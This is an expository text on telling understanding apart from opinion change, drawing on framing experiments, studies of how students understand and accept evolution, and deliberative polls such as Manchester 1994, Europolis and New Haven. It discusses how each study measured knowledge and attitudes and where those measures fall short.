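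In 1997 the political scientists Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw the story that focused on free speech were more tolerant of the Klan than those who saw the story that focused on public order. The stories seem to have changed how much importance viewers gave to public order. Some viewers may have reconsidered their priorities, while others may only have had disorder briefly on their minds. The difference in tolerance would be the same either way, so it cannot show a failure to understand. Emphasis is also one possible cause of the changes of opinion in Manchester's deliberative poll.

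### Meeting the other frame

Most framing experiments give each person only one description, whereas in most political argument people can hear others. In 2004 Druckman tested whether reading a second wording or discussing the problem changes the effects of equivalence framing, including in the disease problem. Some participants read a problem in one wording and answered alone. Others read one wording and then the opposite wording, a *counter-frame* that added no new facts, before they answered. The rest discussed the problem in small groups before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same wording, and in others half had read each wording.

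People who answered alone after reading one wording showed the usual framing effect. The counter-frame largely removed it, and so did discussion in the mixed groups. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording reduced the effect less, and less consistently. Discussion therefore seems to help mainly when someone in the group brings up the other description.

Druckman's experiment gives good evidence that the effect of one-sided wording often disappears once people have also read the other wording. The counter-frame may have helped people understand the choice, but the experiment doesn't establish that. By the time they answered, everyone in the counter-frame condition had read the same two descriptions in a different order, so the two halves would probably choose much alike even if nobody had noticed that the descriptions matched. In the mixed groups, some people may also have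 gone along with whoever sounded most confident. To find out whether people had seen the equivalence, a researcher would have to ask them whether the two certain programs differ, and why.

### Checking a change of opinion

A study of persuasion can borrow the method of the disease problem by asking its own question in two ways. Suppose a researcher asks half the participants whether the council should *forbid* drivers to do 25 miles per hour on Mill Road, and the other half whether it should *allow* them to. "Yes" to the first question means the same as "no" to the second. Here are some invented results, showing the percentage who would stop drivers doing 25:

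| | Asked about forbidding | Asked about allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read the engineer's letter | 40% | 52% |
| Read the letter | 58% | 70% |

The letter shifts the results by 18 points whichever question people answer, and the wording shifts them by 12. A researcher who asked about forbidding before the letter and about allowing afterwards would have attributed a 30-point shift to the letter. If the letter had shifted the results for only one of the questions, there would be reason to doubt that it had changed what people thought about speed.

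Asking the same person both versions of a question can reveal whether they answer inconsistently, but it may also prompt them to make their second answer match their first. People who enjoy thinking hard are swayed by the first wording they see as much as anyone else, but they are more consistent when they answer both versions. They seem to apply the rule that equivalent questions deserve the same answer once they have a chance to notice that the questions are equivalent.

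Rewording a choice can show people that they have made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two money choices side by side, and 73% chose a sure gain of $240 in one and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 in the other. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The options that most people turned down add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the totals, all of them chose the better pair. The disease problem has no such answer, so someone who finds that they choose differently in its two versions knows that something is wrong, but not which choice to give up.

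Researchers can also use the counter-frame to check emphasis framing. They give the bus company's letter to people who have already read the engineer's letter, then ask for their ratings again. A rating that drops back may have depended on hearing only one side. It may also come from someone who understood both letters and cares a great deal about the train, so researchers should ask for reasons along with the new rating.

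Asking people later, as Chaiken's supposed pollster did in a call ten days after the experiment, can show whether a view lasts once they no longer have the message in front of them. Asking about something closely related also helps. Rachev and colleagues found no sign that the wording of the disease problem affected how far people said they were following measures against the coronavirus, although they used only one question about general compliance, which is a rough measure.

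Petra could pass all of these checks. If she trusts the engineer enough, she will still want a lower limit when the researcher rewords the question, when she has read the bus company's letter, and when ten days have passed. Yet she may not understand why the argument gives the council little reason to lower the limit on Station Road, where speed humps already slow the traffic.

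## Teaching evolution to students who may reject it

Some biology students can explain how natural selection works but do not believe that humans evolved. They are like Omar, who followed every step of the engineer's letter and still opposed the lower limit. Others may accept evolution because someone they trust told them it was true, much as Petra accepted the engineer's conclusion. A single score would misdescribe both groups, so education researchers usually measure knowledge of evolution with one questionnaire and acceptance of it with another.

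Assessing understanding separately from belief is also fairer to students. A biology exam should measure what they know. If students lost marks for disbelief, a devout student could fail despite understanding evolution better than classmates who passed.

### Wrong answers built from common mistakes

A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong answer expresses a mistake that students often make. Nettle (2010), in *Understanding of Evolution May Be Improved by Thinking about People*, traces many mistakes about evolution to a confusion between changes that individual organisms go through and changes in a population. Salazar-Enriquez, Guzman-Sepulveda and Peñaloza (2023), in *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students*, describe others, such as the idea that evolution works towards a purpose. Here is an invented item of the kind that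 an inventory on natural selection might contain:

> Most beetles on an island are green and a few are brown. A fire darkens the ground, and birds now spot the green beetles more easily. Fifty generations later, most beetles are brown. What best explains the change?

| Answer | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| A. Brown beetles survived more often and had more young, which inherited their colour. | Natural selection (correct) |
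| B. Green beetles turned brown during their lives and passed the new colour on. | Organisms pass on traits they acquire |
| C. The beetles turned brown because they needed to hide from the birds. | Need causes the change |
| D. In each generation, every beetle was born a little browner than its parents. | The whole population changes together |

A teacher can use the wrong answers to decide what to teach next. If half the class chooses B, the next lesson should be about inheritance. The item tests transfer if the class learned about natural selection from another animal, but only recall if the lesson was about these same beetles. It is also easier than writing an explanation, because the right explanation is already on the page and students have a one in four chance of guessing it.

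To compare classes that start at different levels, researchers often calculate the *normalised gain*, which is the improvement in the score as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (maximum − pre)

Suppose a class averages 8 out of 20 before the lessons and 14 afterwards. Its normalised gain is (14 − 8) / (20 − 8), or 0.5. A class that goes from 14 to 17 also has a normalised gain of 0.5, although it gained half as many marks. The formula works badly for individual students whose scores fall. Someone who drops from 18 to 16 gets −1, and someone who drops from 8 to 6 gets about −0.17, though both lost two marks.

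### Asking students whether they accept evolution

An acceptance scale has no right answers. Students read a series of statements and mark how far they agree with each. The most widely used scale, the Measure of Acceptance of the Theory of Evolution (MATE), has 20 statements on matters such as human evolution, the evidence for the theory and the age of the Earth. The Inventory of Student Evolution Acceptance (I-SEA) has 24, with eight in each of three areas. These statements are invented, one for each area:

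| Area | Statement |
|---|---|
| Microevolution (change within a species) | Over many generations, natural selection can change the colour of a population of beetles. |
| Macroevolution (the origin of new species) | The beetles alive today descend from species that no longer exist. |
| Human evolution | Human beings descend from earlier species of animal. |

A student who chose answer A about the beetles might strongly agree with the first statement and strongly disagree with the last, and a single total score would hide that difference. The choice of scale can also affect a study's conclusions. *Acceptance of evolution by high school students* (Oliveira, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which about 2,300 university students filled in six acceptance scales, with partly conflicting results.

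### Teaching genetics before evolution

A population evolves when some versions of its genes become more common. Students who already know about mutation and inheritance should therefore have less to learn when they reach evolution. *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance* (Mead, Hejmadi and Hurst, 2017) tested this idea in 23 schools in the south of England and in Wales. The 1,886 students were mostly aged 14 to 16; 1,145 learned genetics first and 741 learned evolution first. Teachers chose their own material, so the trial changed only the order of the two topics.

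Students responded to 13 acceptance statements, mostly based on MATE, and answered six questions about genetics and six about evolution. They did this before the lessons and straight afterwards, and 329 of them did it again about three to six months later. Mead and colleagues compared how much scores changed among students who had started with the same score, instead of using normalised gain.

Knowledge of evolution rose by about half a mark out of 6 on average. Only 48% of students improved, and 26% did worse than before. Students who learned genetics first gained 0.4 of a mark more than the others, which is the source of the trial's headline figure of 7%. This extra gain was small, but it cost the schools nothing. In the lower-ability classes, knowledge of evolution improved significantly only among students who learned genetics first.

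The trial was not fully randomised, because heads of science decided which teachers would use which order, and some schools could not change the order they used. More of the lower-ability students learned evolution first, but the advantage of teaching genetics first also appeared when Mead and colleagues analysed higher-ability and lower-ability students separately. It appeared again when they compared the averages of 70 classes, a stricter test because students in one class share a teacher.

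Acceptance also rose after the lessons, by about 2 points on a scale from 13 to 65. The share of students who accepted evolution rose from 78% to 85%. Every student had to learn both topics for their exams, so there was no untaught group for estimating how much of this rise would have happened anyway. The order in which the topics were taught made no detectable difference to acceptance.

Mead and colleagues explain this by the weak link between the two scores. Before the lessons, acceptance and knowledge of evolution had a correlation of 0.24. Part of that could come from students who were good at biology in general, so Mead and colleagues also calculated a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two scores go together among people who are alike on a third. With knowledge of genetics held constant, the correlation was 0.18. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the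 two scores have in common:

0.18² = 0.032, or about 3%

Even if understanding evolution leads students to accept it, an extra 0.4 of a mark would raise acceptance by too little for a trial of this size to detect. The trial is good evidence that a small improvement in understanding can leave acceptance unchanged, but it can't show what a large improvement would do.

Oddly, acceptance of evolution was more closely related to knowledge of genetics (partial correlation 0.39) than to knowledge of evolution. Mead and colleagues suggest that this may reflect little more than students' general ability. The genetics questions were also worth far more marks than the evolution questions, and longer tests usually give more reliable scores.

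In discussions with 76 of the higher-ability students, many said they accepted evolution because their parents or teachers had told them about it. One asked, "if David Attenborough believes in it then why shouldn't everyone else?" A religious student became more willing to accept it after hearing from a teacher that the Pope agreed with some of it. Such deference can raise acceptance without changing a student's score on the beetle question.

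### Studies that find a closer link

*No Missing Link* (2018) reports a survey of 1,100 American adults, chosen to match the national population. The knowledge test had 17 questions worth 26 marks. Each question asked what scientists think, so that people who rejected evolution could still show what they knew about it. Participants then chose one of four accounts of how plants and animals came to exist.

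| Account chosen | Average knowledge score out of 26 |
|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 |
| They developed naturally, with God guiding the process throughout | 12.3 |
| They developed naturally, after God set up the process | 14.3 |
| They developed entirely through natural processes | 15.2 |

People with more knowledge of evolution were more likely to accept it, even after the researchers allowed for religion and politics. But the groups' scores overlapped a great deal. If scores within each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the top row would outscore one from the bottom row about a quarter of the time. Accepting evolution also didn't guarantee much knowledge of it, since 68% of all participants scored below 60%.

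The account people chose was related to about 11% of the variation in their knowledge scores. The British figure of 3% is lower partly because Mead and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of genetics. Without that adjustment, it was about 6% before the lessons and 7% after them. The British students also differed much less from one another in acceptance, so there was less variation in acceptance for knowledge to predict. Only 1% of them scored low on acceptance before the lessons, while 26% of the Americans chose the creationist account.

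Unreliable tests can also make a link look weaker than it is. Salazar-Enriquez and colleagues gave 370 students at private high schools in Monterrey, Mexico, the I-SEA and a ten-question knowledge test, and found a correlation of 0.34. The *reliability* of a test runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how free its scores are from chance variation. It was 0.87 for the I-SEA but only 0.38 for the knowledge test. A standard formula estimates how much this weakens a correlation:

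observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Here the square root is √(0.38 × 0.87) ≈ 0.57, so an observed correlation of 0.34 would imply a true one of about 0.59. This is probably too high, because the ten questions covered several topics. Students who know one topic may not know another, which lowers the estimated reliability even if chance plays little part. Still, measurement error in the six evolution questions may well have lowered the observed correlation in the British trial too.

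High acceptance can also go with modest knowledge. Gefaell, Prieto and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly 1,000 students at ten universities for *Acceptance and knowledge of evolutionary theory among third-year university students in Spain*. The students averaged 87.2 out of 100 on MATE, but only 5.4 out of 10 on the same knowledge test that the Mexican students took.

None of these surveys can show whether understanding evolution leads people to accept it. People who accept it may also be more willing to read about it, and a good education could increase both understanding and acceptance.

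### Questions that mix knowledge with acceptance

For decades, a national survey in the United States asked people whether it was true or false that present-day humans developed from earlier animal species. Researchers counted "true" as the correct answer in a quiz on scientific knowledge. Someone who knows what the theory says but rejects it must either answer "false" and be counted as ignorant, or answer "true" and misreport what they believe.

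Acceptance scales can have the opposite fault of partly measuring understanding. MATE includes statements about what scientists think of evolution. A creationist who knows that nearly all biologists accept the theory would agree with these and score as slightly more accepting than they are. Salazar-Enriquez and colleagues chose the I-SEA partly because other researchers had criticised MATE for mixing acceptance with understanding. When an acceptance scale and a knowledge test both contain mixed items, they partly measure the same thing, so the correlation between them is too high.

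One way to separate knowledge from belief is to ask people what is true according to the theory of evolution. The National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers randomly gave people different versions of the same true-or-false question.

| Original statement | Year | "True" to the original | Change in wording | "True" after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
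| Human beings developed from earlier species | 2012 | 48% | Added "According to the theory of evolution" | 72% |
| The universe began with a big explosion | 2012 | 39% | Added "According to astronomers" | 60% |
| Human beings developed from earlier species | 2016 | 52% | Asked about elephants instead | 74% |
| The universe began with a big explosion | 2016 | 39% | Added "According to astronomers" | 69% |

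This change in wording alters the question, unlike the one in the disease problem, where both versions stated the same facts. A person can answer "true" about what the theory says and "false" about what happened without contradicting themselves. In 2012, the gap in "true" answers between the two versions was 24 percentage points, so perhaps a quarter of Americans knew the theory's claim about human origins but did not accept it.

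That estimate may be too high, because the phrase "according to the theory of evolution" makes the answer easy to guess. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) checked this against people's scores on nine other science questions. If the phrase only prompted good guesses, a correct answer should have become a weaker sign of scientific knowledge, but it became a stronger one. People who answered the reworded question correctly scored 1.7 points higher on the other nine than people who got it wrong, compared with 1.1 points for the original question and 1 point for the question about elephants. Even the reworded question tests only whether someone knows the theory's conclusion, though, so a person could get it right and still choose answer B about the beetles.

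An item that mixes knowledge with acceptance can also make one group look more ignorant than another. In *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026) surveyed 827 American adults. To measure knowledge, they had people mark how far they agreed with five statements about evolution. Atheists and agnostics averaged 24.00 out of 30, and religious respondents, nearly all of them Christian, averaged 21.94.

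Hodson and colleagues then gave the same statements to 769 biology students at a religious university. About half saw "According to science" before each one. They averaged 24.2, compared with 23.2 for those who saw the originals, although the two groups were equally accepting of evolution. One student who saw the added phrase scored 83% on knowledge and 26% on acceptance.

The phrase raised scores by about half the size of the gap between the two groups in the national survey, but mixed questions may not explain half of that gap. The students were a different population, and almost all were religious, so the experiment can't show whether the phrase would have raised atheists' scores too. Hodson and colleagues consider two other explanations for the gap. Religious people may avoid learning about evolution because it threatens their beliefs, or they may feel unwelcome in science and lose interest.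 The phrase could not have taught the students any biology, so these explanations don't account for its effect.

### Climate change and the same measurement problem

Kahan argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that questions about belief in evolution mostly measure a person's cultural identity. About 2,000 American adults took an 18-question test of science knowledge and reasoning. On a good test question, people with higher overall scores are more likely to give the right answer, whatever group they belong to. The question about human evolution failed this check. Among people with average scores, the chance of answering "true" was about 80% for the less religious and 30% for the more religious. Among the more religious, higher scorers were, if anything, slightly less likely to answer "true". When Kahan added "According to the theory of evolution" to the question,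 the difference between the two groups disappeared.

Belief in climate change followed a similar pattern, with politics in place of religion. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would say the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity.

| Score on the science test | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Nearly 80% | Under 20% |
| Well above average (one standard deviation) | 90% | 13% |

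The two parties were further apart among high scorers than among low scorers, which is evidence against the idea that people reject climate science because they are bad at science. Kahan also devised a test of what people know about climate science and concluded from it that Americans with different cultural outlooks disagree little about what scientists have found.

Kahan's explanation is that an ordinary person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can greatly affect their friendships, so it makes sense for people to hold their group's view, and those who reason well are better at finding arguments for it. The figures in the table would also fit a simpler explanation. Well-informed liberals and conservatives may follow different news and trust different experts, so the better reasoners on each side draw firmer conclusions from different premises. To decide between the two, researchers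 would need to vary what people read or what they have to lose by disagreeing with their friends.

Kahan also says that belief in evolution doesn't correlate with understanding it. *No Missing Link* is strong evidence against so broad a claim, since knowledge predicted acceptance even after the researchers controlled for religion and politics. But identity can still be the larger influence on what people say they believe.

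### Whether full understanding should bring acceptance

One objection is that if the evidence for evolution is as strong as biologists say, anyone who rejects the theory must have failed to understand something. A student who scored well on a test and still disagreed would then show only that the test was too easy. Hills's account of understanding partly supports this objection, because on that account nobody can understand why something is true without believing it.

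Kahan uses the term "knowing disbeliever" in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Weekend update* for someone who understands evolution or climate science well but rejects it. He also cites research by Lawson and Worsnop, which found that the students who reasoned best learned the most about evolution. Those who had begun as disbelievers were no more likely to say they believed in it afterwards. At the university in Hodson and colleagues' experiment, graduating students scored in the 96th percentile nationally on the part of a biology exam that covers evolution, yet acceptance there is only 60 to 75%. These averages can't show that the best-informed students were the ones who rejected the theory, but they make it hard to attribute all the rejection to ignorance.

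The objection also fails to distinguish understanding how the theory works from understanding why biologists think it is true. A historian of science can explain Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire, and can see that it predicts answer B about the beetles, without believing it. The beetle question tests whether students understand how natural selection works. A student could answer twenty such questions correctly without knowing any of the evidence that evolution produced the species alive today, and it would not be surprising if that student rejected the theory.

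The objection is more persuasive when applied to the evidence. Fossils, anatomy and DNA point to much the same family tree. A student who sees how unlikely this agreement would be if species had separate origins has a strong reason to accept evolution. But even this student might reject it if they trust scripture over any scientific finding about the past. Another lesson on fossils would not settle the matter, because the student and the biologist disagree about how far to trust scripture.

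A researcher could test whether students understand the evidence by asking what discovery would count heavily against the theory. A good answer would be a rabbit fossil in rock much older than the first fish. Many students who accept evolution might struggle with this question too. In the discussions that Mead and colleagues held, students knew there was evidence for evolution, but few could describe any of it in detail.

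## Two deliberative polls and their knowledge quizzes

Biologists agree on how natural selection works, so a teacher can mark a student's account of it right or wrong, whether or not the student believes it. There is no agreed answer to how long burglars should spend in prison, but people can be right or wrong about relevant facts, such as how many prisoners the country already has. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers ask a sample of the public about a policy, give them time to learn about it and discuss it, and then ask them again. Many of these polls also include a short knowledge quiz before and after.

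The organisers start with an ordinary survey of a random sample. They then invite the people surveyed to spend a weekend together, and send them a booklet with the main arguments for and against each proposal. At the weekend, participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. A trained moderator leads each group and makes sure competing arguments come up. The groups also prepare questions for panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again.

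An ordinary poll records what people think, even if they have hardly considered the question. The organisers of a deliberative poll claim to show what the public would think if it knew more and thought harder. For this to be true, the participants must resemble the public, and any changes in their views must come from what they have learned and thought about. If they gave way to a confident participant or wanted to please the organisers, their final answers would be weak evidence of what an informed public would think.

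### Manchester, 1994

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place over a weekend in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) report in *Considered Opinions* that interviewers surveyed 869 people from across Britain, 301 of whom attended. The participants spent five and a half hours in small groups and another five questioning experts and members of parliament. They resembled those who stayed at home in most respects, but knew somewhat more about law and politics beforehand.

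The questionnaire had 52 items, 49 on policy and three on disputed factual claims. The average answer changed significantly on 35 of them. On a five-point scale, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for the right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. On some items, individuals changed their answers even though the average stayed about the same. Average support for the death penalty remained at about 3.8, but only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times.

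The Manchester poll had no randomised control group, so the same changes might have happened without the weekend. Luskin and colleagues reply that nothing obvious in the news would explain the changes. They add that most of the significant changes in a 1996 American deliberative poll held up in a comparison with people who had not taken part. It seems unlikely that the whole country changed its mind within a few weeks about something as specific as the right to silence.

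Participants also judged eight statements true or false, four about law and four about politics. "Don't know" counted as wrong, so a score could fall well below the 50% expected from guessing.

| Statement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe (true) | 49.7% | 80.0% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community together (true) | 20.3% | 58.0% |
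| A jury can try someone in a magistrates' court (false) | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death (false) | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| *Average for the four legal statements* | 53.3% | 71.4% |
| *Average for three political statements* | 50.3% | 48.8% |

The political average leaves out one badly worded statement about the electoral register. Participants had evidently learned some facts about prisons, but nothing more about, say, the number of members of parliament. The two large gains were both on true statements, while all the political statements were false. People who had only become more willing to answer "true" would show a similar pattern, and scores did fall on four of the six false statements. But they fell by only about 5 points or less, far too little to explain gains of 30 and 38 points.

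This quiz tests only recall, the first of the five levels of test for the Mill Road letter. Someone who learns that Britain has the most prisoners in Western Europe might conclude that prison isn't working, since crime was rising anyway, or that Britain has more criminals and needs more cells. To find out whether participants understood an argument about prison, the organisers would have had to ask how such a fact bears on sentencing.

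One of the disputed claims on the questionnaire comes a little closer to this. It said that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals, which is a premise in a common argument for sending fewer people there. Agreement rose only from 3.35 to 3.48, while support for sending more offenders to prison fell by much more. If this argument changed people's minds, they accepted its conclusion more readily than its premise. They may instead have been thinking of how much prison costs, which Luskin and colleagues say made an impression on many of them, but no item asked about cost.

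### Final scores and gains

To show that learning changed opinions, Luskin and colleagues had to connect people's quiz scores to their answers on the opinion questionnaire. They argue that it would be misleading to check whether the people whose scores rose most also changed their opinions most, because people who know a lot at the start have no room to improve on a short, easy quiz. Those people may still learn the most, since new information is easier to absorb for someone who already knows the subject.

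Suppose, for example, that a complete test of the subject had 100 questions and the organisers used only the seven easiest.

| Participant | Complete test, before | Complete test, after | Short quiz, before | Short quiz, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 20 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Tom | 60 | 80 | 7 | 7 |
| Grace | 80 | 80 | 7 | 7 |

Tom learned twice as much as Leila, but Leila gained two marks on the quiz and Tom gained none. The normalised gain that science educators use would not help, because it measures the share of possible improvement a person achieves, and Tom's score could not improve. Luskin and colleagues therefore use the final score, which correctly puts Tom ahead of Leila. But it also puts Grace, who learned nothing, ahead of Leila, because a final score cannot separate people who learned from people who already knew.

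Luskin and colleagues combined most of the policy items into five indices, each running from 0 to 1. They then estimated how far the change on each index depended on two things:

change in opinion = a + b × (final quiz score) + c × (own starting opinion − group's average starting opinion)

The final score predicted change on four of the five indices: punishment, police powers, suspects' rights and self-protection, which covers measures such as neighbourhood watch schemes. People who got all seven questions right (excluding the electoral register statement) moved 7 to 10% of the scale further than people who got none right, in the same direction as the whole sample. For comparison, the average change on police powers was only about 6% of the scale. The final score did not predict change on the fifth index, which covers social causes of crime such as poor discipline in schools.

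A footnote in *Considered Opinions* weakens the case that learning was responsible for the change in opinions. Luskin and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the final quiz score with the score from before the weekend. They say they prefer the final score partly for "rhetorical" reasons, because it is less satisfying to show that people who start with more information change more. But if both scores predict the change equally well, the results do not show that the change came from anything people learned in Manchester.

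Knowledge could still have mattered. In McGuire's model of persuasion, people who know more about a subject take in messages about it better, so Tom and Grace might both have followed the experts' arguments more easily than Leila did. Or well-informed people may pay more attention, including to which opinions the speakers seem to favour. Education does not appear to be the explanation, since it did not predict change on any of the five indices. Luskin and Fishkin report in *Deliberation and Learning* that across a series of deliberative polls, the people who knew most at the end often accounted for more than their share of the overall change. The additional polls make the pattern more secure, but a final score is still ambiguous.

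### Testing for group pressure

People might also have changed their minds to fit in with the others at their table. Such pressure tends to make groups more extreme, as members move further in the direction that most of them already favoured. It should also make members' opinions more alike. Luskin and colleagues looked at 20 groups on five indices, which gives 100 cases. The group's average moved further from the middle of the scale in 46 cases, and members' opinions drew closer together in 53, both about what chance would produce.

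The third test used the formula above. People who started far from their group's average moved a long way towards it. This could happen without conformity, because anyone with an extreme opinion has more room to move towards the middle than away from it, and some extreme answers are careless ones that the person would not repeat. When Luskin and colleagues separated each person's starting opinion from the group's, the person's own starting opinion explained most of the effect. Being in the group with the highest starting average instead of the lowest shifted opinion by about 4% of the scale. Even that small shift could have come from good arguments that the majority happened to make.

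These tests compare one group with another, so they cannot detect pressure that all the groups shared. The results suggest that the groups shared some influence. All 20 began in favour of giving the police more powers, and none became keener. They all also began in favour of tackling social causes, and every group became keener on that. The groups had the same booklet, panels and organisers. Every group would move the same way if the panels had better arguments on one side, but also if participants deferred to the experts.

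Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that learning includes taking in new perspectives and interpretations, and that they could not measure this. This matters in one of their own examples, where experts who defended suspects' rights asked participants to imagine that the police had wrongly accused them. Some participants may have seen for the first time why a right to silence could protect an innocent person. Others may have felt the unfairness vividly for a weekend, which would make the change an emphasis framing effect. Either change could happen without any improvement in quiz scores. The Deliberative Reason Index, a later measure, scores people's reasons together with their preferences, but the Manchester questionnaire had no comparable measure.

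### Europolis, 2009

Fifteen years later, a poll called Europolis brought together 348 people from across the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change, just before the European Parliament elections. Unlike the Manchester poll, it had a control group. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compared the participants with 729 people from a separate random sample, who answered questions in April and August but did not attend.

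| Average on a 0–10 scale | Participants, April | Participants, August | Controls, April | Controls, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of immigration | 5.47 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Putting the climate before economic growth | 5.87 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |
| Feeling European | 7.11 | 7.53 | 6.76 | 6.83 |

After adjustment for age, education, politics and other differences, taking part had a significant effect on seven of the eight attitudes that Sanders examined. Sanders tested five possible reasons for these changes in opinion.

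The first was self-selection, because people who give up a weekend to discuss politics may be unusually willing to change their minds. Sanders weighted the participants to match the controls on gender, education and interest in politics, and the effect remained. This helps, but weighting cannot adjust for open-mindedness if nobody measured it.

The second was knowledge, measured by a quiz scored from 0 to 6. Participants and controls took the same quiz, and only the participants improved noticeably. Unlike Luskin and colleagues, Sanders used the gain from April to August. The table shows how much each extra correct answer added to or subtracted from a participant's attitude score in August, allowing for where they started. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero.

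| Attitude | Effect of one extra correct answer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of immigration | −0.07 | 0.181 |
| Importance of immigration | −0.07 | 0.505 |
| Putting the climate before economic growth | 0.03 | 0.758 |
| Importance of climate change | −0.04 | 0.375 |
| Feeling European | −0.02 | 0.762 |
| Wanting the EU to decide more policies | 0.08 | 0.060 |
| Satisfaction with EU democracy | −0.01 | 0.856 |
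| Overall opinion of EU membership | 0.10 | 0.064 |

None of these reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and five of the eight are negative. Sanders also tried the final score, as Luskin and colleagues would have done. It had a significant effect on only one attitude, the importance of immigration, and that effect was negative. The choice between gains and final scores therefore does not explain why the Manchester and Europolis polls produced different results.

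The other three explanations were the quality of discussion in each group, conformity to the group, and arguments that clarified people's thinking. Sanders had to rely on participants' own ratings for all but conformity, because researchers had analysed the discussions in only seven of the 25 groups, too few for a reliable comparison. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how useful the documents, experts, politicians and informal conversations had been in clarifying their thinking, so these ratings capture only a feeling of understanding.

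Sanders tested knowledge and these explanations using eight measures on each of eight attitudes. About three of the 64 results would be significant by chance alone. Four were significant, and one of those went in the opposite direction to the prediction. Sanders concludes that the effect is real but that none of the five explanations accounts for it.

That is a fair reading of the data, but the quiz could have missed a link between knowledge and opinion change. With only six questions, it was a rough measure, and random error would hide a weak link. Sanders also measured the gain in August, more than two months after the event. People can keep an opinion and forget what led them to it, as Carpenter's experiment suggested, so some participants may have changed their minds because of facts they learned in May and had forgotten by August. In Manchester, by contrast, participants took the second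 quiz at the end of the weekend.

Sanders also suggests, drawing on the work of the political scientist John Zaller, that learning may reinforce what people already believe, so that supporters of immigration become more supportive and opponents more opposed. These shifts would cancel out in an average, and quiz results would appear to have no effect. This could explain the coefficients, but not why the participants as a whole moved in one direction.

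Sanders suggests that the explanation may lie in the event itself. Deliberative polls are mostly the work of liberal-minded academics and their colleagues, and participants may have absorbed the organisers' outlook even though the organisers tried to be neutral. Participants became more favourable to the European Union although it was not one of the two topics. The suggestion is plausible, but an earlier EU-wide deliberative poll, in which participants discussed whether Turkey should join the EU, did not show the same strong effect. Spending three days with friendly people from other countries could also make someone feel more European without deferring to the organisers. Sanders proposes running events that differ only in their overall presentation, which would be the right way to test the suggestion.

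### Changing the order of topics

The simplest way to learn what discussion contributes is to have some participants discuss a topic before others do. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues did this in a 2002 poll in New Haven, Connecticut, reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Half the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed the tax first. Everyone answered the questionnaire before the weekend, after the first topic and at the end.

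For tax sharing, the opinion scale runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means a person prefers voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue. The quiz figures are for the two questions about tax.

| Group | Measure | Before the weekend | After the first topic | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax first (68 people) | Opinion | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| | Quiz | 23.5% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
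| Airport first (64 people) | Opinion | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| | Quiz | 27.3% | 33.6% | 52.3% |

Each group changed its opinion mainly while discussing tax, which is also when it learned most about tax. Both groups had received the booklet, come to the same place and met the same organisers, so a general wish to please the hosts is a poor explanation for the difference between them at the midpoint. This is the best evidence from these polls that the sessions themselves changed people's minds.

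The airport results were less clear. By the midpoint, opinion had moved by 0.17 in the groups that had discussed the airport and by 0.09 in those that had not, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues point out that the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and only seven that mentioned tax sharing. People had probably already heard most of the arguments about the airport.

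Random assignment shows that the tax session raised both quiz scores and support for sharing, but not that the first caused the second. Participants may have come to support sharing because they trusted the experts or went along with their neighbours. One tax question asked whether towns with the most valuable property tend to have the lowest, average or highest tax rates. The correct answer, "the lowest", could be a premise in an argument for sharing. A rich town can raise the money it needs at a low rate, which attracts more businesses, and the poorer towns nearby get nothing from them. A participant who chose the correct answer might have understood this argument or just remembered the answer. Farrar and colleagues conclude that participants "know what they are supporting or opposing and why". Their quiz gives some evidence that participants knew what they were supporting or opposing,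 but it did not test whether they knew why.

### Arguments aimed at one person

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, used transcripts to study what participants said to each other, which quizzes and questionnaires don't record. The transcripts came from a 2004 American deliberative poll in which 264 people in 15 groups discussed the Iraq war, trade and other national issues by online voice chat. Coders recorded whether each of 2,332 relevant statements gave reasons and whether the speaker was addressing a particular person or the whole group.

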